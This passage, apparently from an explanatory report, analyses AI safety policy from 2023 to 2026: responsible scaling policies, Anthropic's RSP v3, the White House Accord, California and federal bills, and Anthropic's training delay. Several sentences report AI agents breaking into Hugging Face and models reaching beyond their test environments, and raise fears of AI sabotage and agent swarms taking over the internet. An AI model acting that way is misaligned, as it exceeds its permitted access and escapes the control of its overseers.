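A reader of Hubinger's post doubted both hopes. The reader objected that tests can cover only the problems somebody has thought of, and that an unforeseen problem is a central way people might die. Hubinger answered that a deep enough understanding of a model would reveal those problems too. The reader also feared that when the time came to stop, companies would continue with government backing and say they were doing everything practical. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said it was part of why he wanted more public scrutiny of the policies.

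Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had studied nuclear safety, thought the whole design of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) was wrong. In most dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then searches systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimates their likelihood and adds protections until the total risk falls below the limit. The US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical rate of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 years. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) complained that RSPs had no such number. Anthropic had based one threshold on whether a model could help most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could, and saw no way to answer without a stated limit on risk.

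He also attacked the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because every company considers itself one of the good ones. These criticisms follow from the text of the policies, and a reader who thought catastrophe very unlikely could accept them.

Campos's stronger charge depended on how dangerous ASL-3 systems would be. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, and several put the yearly probability of extinction from such a system above 1%, with some estimates reaching 5%. He therefore suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be a more apt name. Anthropic has used ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Even if the risk was 5% a year, humanity had about a 92% chance of surviving until December 2026, so the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence about whether those estimates were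 right.

Karnofsky and Christiano supported RSPs although neither thought the risk was small. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at 10–90% if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, and wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. But he feared a partial pause, in which only the most worried developers stopped, or in which progress jumped once a temporary ban ended. He considered RSPs a way to build wider agreement, because people who thought the risk was remote, or who mainly wanted America to stay ahead, might still agree to pause under certain conditions.

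In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) might cut the risk tenfold, mainly because he expected clear signs of danger before a catastrophe. He added that the remaining risk could still be unacceptable, since a private company that causes a 1% risk of extinction is hardly "responsible". He thought a durable global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He believed RSPs made effective regulation more likely, and would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they made it harder.

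### When promises get in the way of laws

Christiano's condition can be turned into a calculation. Suppose that without voluntary policies there is a 30% chance of an effective law, which would remove 95% of the risk. On average, 71.5% of the original risk then remains. Suppose also that companies have a 20% chance of adopting good policies and keeping to them, and that this removes 90% of the risk if no law comes. All these figures are invented except the last, which is Christiano's tenfold cut. If *r* is the chance of an effective law once the policies exist, the share of the risk that remains is

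0.05r + 0.82(1 − r)

The policies reduce the risk as long as *r* stays above about 14%, so they could halve the chance of a law and still do some good. If companies have only a 5% chance of keeping to good policies, that threshold rises to about 27%, and even a small loss of political will makes the policies a mistake. If companies have more than about a 32% chance of keeping to good policies, the policies help even if they make a law impossible.

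The law and the policies each remove a share of the original risk, so its size does not affect the verdict. Two people with p(doom)s of 5% and 80% should reach the same verdict if they agree about companies and legislators. A grader who thinks alignment is hard would dispute the tenfold cut, because safeguards that nobody knows how to build cannot remove 90% of the risk. This grader would expect the policies to do little good and would worry more about losing a law.

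The record since 2023 is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish such documents, but none of these laws makes companies pause at a threshold. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka argued that safety advocates should have asked governments directly to limit the computing power used for training. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into testing and conditional commitments instead. A defender of RSPs replied that there had been even less appetite for direct limits, which, if true, means the policies took little support away from them.

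### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

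| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI helps expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
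| People rely heavily on AI that could sabotage their work and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the AI's abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not do this |
| AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI's own goals |

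Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model at the last threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

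The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its models, including any it uses internally that pose significant extra risks. If it defends a decision largely by arguing that other developers create much of the same danger anyway, its board and the trust that protects its mission must approve the report. It must also publish a Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its progress. An outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model at the last threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

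Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: governments had become less interested in safety rules, some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

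Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, added a reason from inside the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. He also thought the old policy worked best when its goals were achievable. Its goals for resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, got many departments to cooperate, whereas the ASL-4 goals were so daunting that nobody knew where to start.

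Karnofsky also explained that he favors modest improvements because he rejects the idea that disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safety measures. The value of a small improvement depends heavily on the starting chance of success. If an improvement raises the odds of success by a tenth, the chance of success rises by 2.4 percentage points for someone who started at 50%, but by only 0.2 for someone who started at 2%. A grader who thinks alignment is hard can therefore agree that the new policy makes Anthropic somewhat safer and still consider the gain trivial.

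### How supporters and critics graded the change

Not everyone with a bleak view of AI risk disapproved of the rewrite. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, yet he thought it was right to abandon the old policy, which he called obviously unworkable. He objected to how employees had described the old policy. He said they had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company "to a mast", and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

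Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he praised it for saying so before it reached the thresholds. He feared the company would now use its rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic announced a training delay that November.

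He overstated the change when he wrote that Anthropic was now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first unless others explicitly committed to hold back. The new policy still requires a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, whatever others have promised. But he is right about the more common case, in which the company can't tell how close its rivals are, because the policy doesn't require it to wait then.

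Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, compared the old and new policies item by item. Their first reaction was negative, but their view improved as they studied the details. They noted that once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, the earlier policy required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy replaces that threshold with a much higher one. But no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in as structured a way as Anthropic did.

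Williams and Freund also worried less than others about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it. Invented scores on two criteria can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose a grader gives the old policy 6 out of 10 for stopping dangerous development and 3 for informing the public, and gives the new policy 2 and 7. The weight the grader puts on stopping dangerous development is *w*.

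Old policy = 6w + 3(1 − w)

New policy = 2w + 7(1 − w)

The old policy ranks higher if *w*, the weight on stopping, is above one half. If the grader doubts that Anthropic would really have paused and halves the old policy's mark for stopping to 3, *w* has to exceed 0.8 for the old policy to rank higher. The ranking can therefore change even though the text of both policies stays the same. A grader who thinks alignment is hard might put nearly all the weight on stopping, while one who thinks it is tractable might give more weight to information that helps other companies and governments improve their safeguards.

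Eliezer Yudkowsky would rate both versions of the policy low on getting a company to stop, since he said he had never had the faintest confidence in it. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. Earlier statements matter because anyone can claim foresight after a promise fails. The reader who warned Hubinger in 2023 that companies might continue anyway had put the concern in writing at the time, but the policy changed before any company had to choose between stopping and breaking it.

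Supporters of the change relied on their own assumptions about what was possible. The researcher known as davidad thought that an international agreement to slow AI was no longer plausible and that racing had therefore become the right strategy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed the view that earlier commitments had made sense only as steps towards such an agreement. Hubinger now says people should put less trust in the original case for RSPs, because it depended on governments turning them into law. If the political mood after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 made an agreement more likely, it also weakened the argument that the change was right because an agreement was no longer plausible.

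Chris Painter of METR liked the new transparency but worried about the loss of the old policy's thresholds, any one of which could trigger a warning and halt development. With a series of reports instead, the danger might rise so gradually that nobody reacts. His concern would make sense to any grader who expects warning signs before a catastrophe. It matters less to one who expects a sudden jump in AI ability, because then neither thresholds nor reports would give warning in time.

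Scott Alexander noted in *Open Thread 424* (2026) that version 3.0 also lacked a promise protesters were asking AI companies to make, which was to stop if every other company in the world did the same. Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone was that it would lose its position in the race, and this promise would not have had that effect. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in that month's edition.

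### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator should assess them, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement.

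The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The Accord covers more companies than Anthropic's policy but commits each one to less. Its four layers include no capability thresholds and no rule for when a company must stop. If an auditor finds a fault, the company should correct it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

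Compared with no commitment, the Accord looks like progress. Companies do much of their own safety testing, and an outside auditor could catch mistakes or wishful thinking. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made this comparison when he called the Accord a significant positive step. A grader who sees AI as a normal technology could agree without believing in catastrophe, because three signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

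A grader who wants binding law has to decide whether the Accord makes it more or less likely. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, but Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. In the earlier calculation, suppose the Accord is certain to remove a tenth of the risk when there is no effective law. It would then do more harm than good if it cut the chance of such a law from 30% to below about 22%. A larger benefit would justify a larger drop in that chance, but even a grader who expects the audits to bring real improvements should care about this effect.

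The Accord does not address the main problem for people who want AI development to slow down or stop. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI. If the audits provided evidence for such an agreement, its supporters could welcome them. They could oppose the audits if the results reassured politicians that the companies had the danger under control.

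A company that hires an outside auditor has kept that part of its promise, but that alone doesn't show whether its controls can contain a dangerous model. A grader who thinks alignment is tractable would want to know what faults the auditors found and whether the companies fixed them. A grader who thinks alignment is hard would ask what happens if a fault has no known fix, and the Accord has no provision for that case.

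## Compromise in AI legislation, from California's SB 1047 to the federal bills of 2026

The White House Accord is not binding, and companies can rewrite their own safety policies, so many people who fear catastrophe have put more hope in legislation. Since 2024, lawmakers and campaigners have faced the same choice between backing a bill with few powers that might pass and holding out for a stronger one that probably won't. California tried a stronger bill first.

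### What California gave up

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut their models down. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review the developers' annual certifications.

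In August 2024 Wiener gave up several of the bill's powers. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that he dropped the new office and the criminal penalty for lying to the authorities. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments also removed the explicit mention of model shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order. In the largest concession, the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices until critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* says that Anthropic requested this change and that it significantly reduced the protection the bill offered.

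How much protection was lost depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. If smaller accidents come first, the threat of being sued over them still gives companies a reason to be careful. Someone who thinks alignment is hard and expects a sudden jump in AI ability would see little use in a lawsuit that can't be filed until harm is imminent.

Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company valued the pressure to invest in safety science but still disliked a state agency's power to set binding requirements for private auditors. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. Both houses passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

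Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any California law to rest on empirical evidence. That condition is reasonable if there is time to collect the evidence and the first serious failure will be survivable. In a post quoted by Legal Dive, Wiener answered that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

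In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that governments have to regulate AI while companies are developing it, and that rules about use would come too late because nobody could enforce them on users, let alone on the AI systems. His argument assumes that AI might escape control. Representative Zoe Lofgren had objected to the bill on economic grounds. CoinGeek quotes her warning to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California.

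Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, traces what was lost between SB 1047 and SB 53. The shutdown requirement was dropped. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition, but it kept a faster incident-reporting deadline of 72 hours.

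Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without asking for such a trade. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company's reason that powerful AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". This argument relies on short timelines, and someone who expected AI to advance slowly would have had less reason to settle for a state law.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI approves of the law's light touch, but he notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI publish more.

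### The federal bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined twice-yearly audits of the largest AI companies with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build AI. The sponsors later split the draft into eleven bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and saw a chance of a floor vote on a combined package in December.

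In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules, according to Quartz (2026), and the company published a framework for them. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and was circulating it in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill's main terms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September.

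| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | Congress bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development until a new agency has set rules |
| What danger is required | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk with the same figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | None |
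| Who checks the companies | Auditors whom the government licenses | Evaluators who register with the government but need no licence | The new agency, which must approve advanced systems |
| What happens to state laws | The Act overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The draft overrides similar laws and limits states' power to suspend a model | The sponsors' summary mentions no override |

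According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an emergency order on a preliminary finding. The company could then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

Auditors could not apply the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) without a risk model. The bill treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's expected benefits are $100 billion and an auditor values the loss from a catastrophe at $1 quadrillion. The model passes only if the auditor puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. An auditor who shared Hubinger's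 estimate of the risk would probably fail every frontier model, while one as unworried as Jerry Kaplan would pass them all.

The bill also lets officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power and spending that determine whom it covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, as Newsom feared in 2024, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Verdicts on Anthropic's draft

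Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and made it harder to stop a model in an emergency. He expected that, without licensing, auditors would compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He did like the draft's provisions for continuous auditing and auditors' access to information.

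Most of the other safety advocates Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* were harsher. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does. It would tell judges to consider the harm to the developer from stopping a model, without telling them to consider the harm from letting it run. It would also reduce the states' power to stop a model. Nate Soares objected that judges already have difficulty stopping a company from building an AI that endangers everyone, and that the draft would make this harder. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, asked how Anthropic could still think its June proposals sufficient after that summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation.

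Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the draft with different alternatives. Bullock praises it relative to what other companies had offered, Calvin compares it with current law, and Mowshowitz compares it with the FRONTIER Act and with what a later Congress might pass. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Wiener instead questioned whether the draft met a condition Anthropic had set in June, that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's framework.

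Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage thresholds, which came from California's law. He argued that a judge was needed because the government could abuse a power to halt models, but agreed the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz considered a big improvement.

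Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, because in June the Trump administration had used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz saw the same episode as a reason to create a formal shutdown procedure, since officials can already stop a model by improvising. He wanted the procedure to stop the model first and let the company challenge the order quickly afterwards. Someone who thinks one mistake could be permanent will accept some wrongful shutdowns for the sake of speed, while someone who sees little chance of catastrophe has more reason to worry about a president punishing a company he dislikes.

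Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft ignores fraud and any disaster that would kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act sets the same death and damage thresholds, so much of this objection applies to it too. Mowshowitz also wants lower thresholds, but to give early warning. He notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed many people, would not have met the thresholds as written.

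Other critics thought the draft went too far. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

### Verdicts on a ban

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban, a penalty they compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* is narrower, covering AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Some existing models might already meet the broader definition. Both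 definitions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of frontier labs endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, so he would choose a strong law even if it was unlikely to pass. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, made a weaker assumption about the risk. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people shouldn't play such games.

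The day before the launch, President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He was using the word for AI in general, so he was rejecting far more regulation than this bill contains. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker measures.

### A weak bill and a strong bill

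Suppose campaigners can back either a weak bill with a 60% chance of passing or a strong one with a 5% chance. A bill's expected value is its chance of passing multiplied by how much the law would reduce the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Grader | Reduction from the weak law | Reduction from the strong law | Value of the weak bill | Value of the strong bill |
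|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable-alignment | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hard-alignment | 0.02 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.50 |

People who think alignment is tractable expect disclosure and audits to push companies into applying alignment methods that work, but those who think it is hard don't expect any law to help much unless it stops development.

The weak bill is twelve times as likely to pass, so the strong one is the better choice only if it would reduce the risk more than twelve times as much. The tractable-alignment grader estimates that it would reduce the risk four times as much and therefore prefers the weak bill, while the hard-alignment grader estimates 500 times as much and prefers the strong one. Neither preference would change if the grader decided that both bills would reduce the risk only a tenth as much.

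Political forecasts can also change the verdict. If the strong bill's chance rises to 15%, the tractable-alignment grader values both bills equally at 0.30, and at 20% the grader should prefer the strong one. Mowshowitz and Bullock both thought the political mood had moved towards safety since July. In October Mowshowitz expected control of the House, and probably the Senate, to change soon, and he thought it was a mistake to offer concessions to the outgoing Congress. Someone with moderate beliefs about alignment could agree with him.

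The table leaves out what happens after a weak bill passes, an assumption people seldom state. Let *k* be the chance that a strong law later replaces the weak one. If the weak bill fails, the strong bill keeps its 5% chance. With *w* for the reduction from the weak law and *s* for the reduction from the strong law, backing the weak bill is worth

0.6 × [(1 − k)w + ks] + 0.4 × 0.05s

Holding out for the strong bill is worth 0.05s, as before.

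| Chance that a strong law follows the weak one (k) | Value of backing the weak bill, tractable-alignment | Value of backing the weak bill, hard-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| *Holding out for the strong bill* | *0.10* | *0.50* |

The tractable-alignment grader backs the weak bill in every row. The hard-alignment grader, who valued the strong bill about forty times as highly as the weak one when the two seemed to be alternatives, changes sides once *k* passes about 4.8%. This grader sees almost no direct benefit in the weak law, so the verdict depends on whether passing it raises or lowers the chance of a strong law from the original 5%. Two people who are certain that alignment is very hard can still disagree about SB 53, because one expects it to lead to stronger laws and the other expects politicians to be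 satisfied with it.

For a bill that overrides existing laws, *w* must also subtract the risk reduction those laws already provide. If state laws reduce the risk by 0.4 points and the federal law that replaces them reduces it by 0.3, then *w* is −0.1, and a high chance of passing counts against the bill. Calvin's verdict on Anthropic's draft is, in effect, that *w* is negative.

### What followed SB 53

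Stronger proposals followed the modest state laws. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which made outside audits compulsory after California and New York had dropped them. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June federal draft built on this requirement and greatly expanded it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions largely matched those in the state laws, and Bullock found passages in it copied almost word for word from SB 53. He describes the state laws as foundations for later efforts.

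The sequence alone doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the stronger proposals. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to support a bill. Congress might have reacted to Mythos even without the state laws, but its staff would have had less text to borrow. The proposals also haven't become law yet, so the evidence for a high *k* is still incomplete.

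In 2025, before SB 53 became law, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied against the plan, and *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) mentions a letter of protest from seventeen Republican governors. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

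By then SB 53 had become a target. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked text that called the law burdensome and the catastrophic risk that motivated it "purely speculative". The order Trump signed in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that this effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

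Obernolte supported the 2025 measure, which would have overridden state laws and put essentially nothing in their place. In 2026 he offered federal audits and disclosure rules in exchange for the override. The state laws probably contributed to this change, since companies that faced several sets of rules had a reason to accept a single national one. This is some evidence that a weak law can strengthen its supporters' bargaining position.

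A weak federal law might have the opposite effect if it stops the states from doing more. Bullock judged the June draft harmful overall for this reason, even though he thought its safety provisions were the best yet proposed. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so he feared that a framework written in 2026 could stay in place indefinitely while the technology outgrew it. He said he would accept an override limited to the subjects the federal law regulated. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that, because it overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports and leaves most others alone. But Illinois had just gone further than California on the subjects it overrides.

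If Bullock is right, *k* depends on who passes the weak law. A state law leaves other states and Congress free to go further, while a federal law that overrides state laws leaves that mostly to Congress. A grader who assumes alignment is hard could therefore support SB 53 and oppose a federal bill with stricter rules without contradiction.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act are betting that a federal agency, once it exists, will gain powers over time. Bullock himself argues that only the federal government could handle a serious emergency, and that it needs years to build the expertise. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent auditing, calls the Act a starting point and wants to add powers that officials could use before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose priority is catastrophic risk, also wants Congress to pass the Act.

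### Compliance cost, openness and market concentration

The normal-technology grader puts every reduction in the earlier tables close to zero. This grader would ask what the bills cost companies, whether outsiders can still study and build AI, and whether a few firms end up controlling it.

SB 53 does well by these criteria. *Be It Enacted*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that carefully written disclosure rules are not a major burden on large developers, most of which already produce such documents. Publication also gives outsiders more information, and the law spares small companies. A hard-alignment grader could cite the fact that most large developers already produce these documents as proof that the law changes little. Fifty different state laws would do worse by the same criteria. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned in testimony to a House committee that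 state laws could stall AI's benefits, and Obernolte's office makes a similar case for a uniform national standard. The normal-technology grader may therefore welcome the override that worries the other two.

The FRONTIER Act would cost more, but its size thresholds protect start-ups from most of the cost. Its main disclosure duties apply only to companies that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. If compliance cost a hypothetical $5 million over three years, the smallest company covered would spend 10% of its revenue on it, though this would equal only 0.5% of its AI spending. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, where the stricter auditing duties begin, the same cost would be 0.1% of revenue. Larger firms would still find the rules easier to bear, so the Act might slightly favour concentration.

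Anthropic's draft might be cheaper to comply with because it doesn't require auditors to be licensed, and its court procedure protects companies from arbitrary orders. But a leading company wrote these rules, and they would burden its smaller competitors if Sacks is right about the lower threshold. Matthew Petti argues in *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (Reason, 2026) that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, are trying to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly.

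Petti published that article the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, but he also argued against bans on uncontrolled research, which he thinks would leave the public knowing less about AI and without the technology to defend itself against harmful uses. The Sanders-Casar ban would restrict the leading labs too, so its effect on concentration is less clear, but a long pause could protect companies that already have successful products from new competitors. The normal-technology grader would probably rank SB 53 first and the ban last, while a hard-alignment grader who considered only each law's effects if passed would rank the ban first.

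## Anthropic's six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on every frontier lab. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, but it can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work immediately.

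Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says that Anthropic delayed training because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

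### The argument for slowing down

Amodei (2026) had made the general case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

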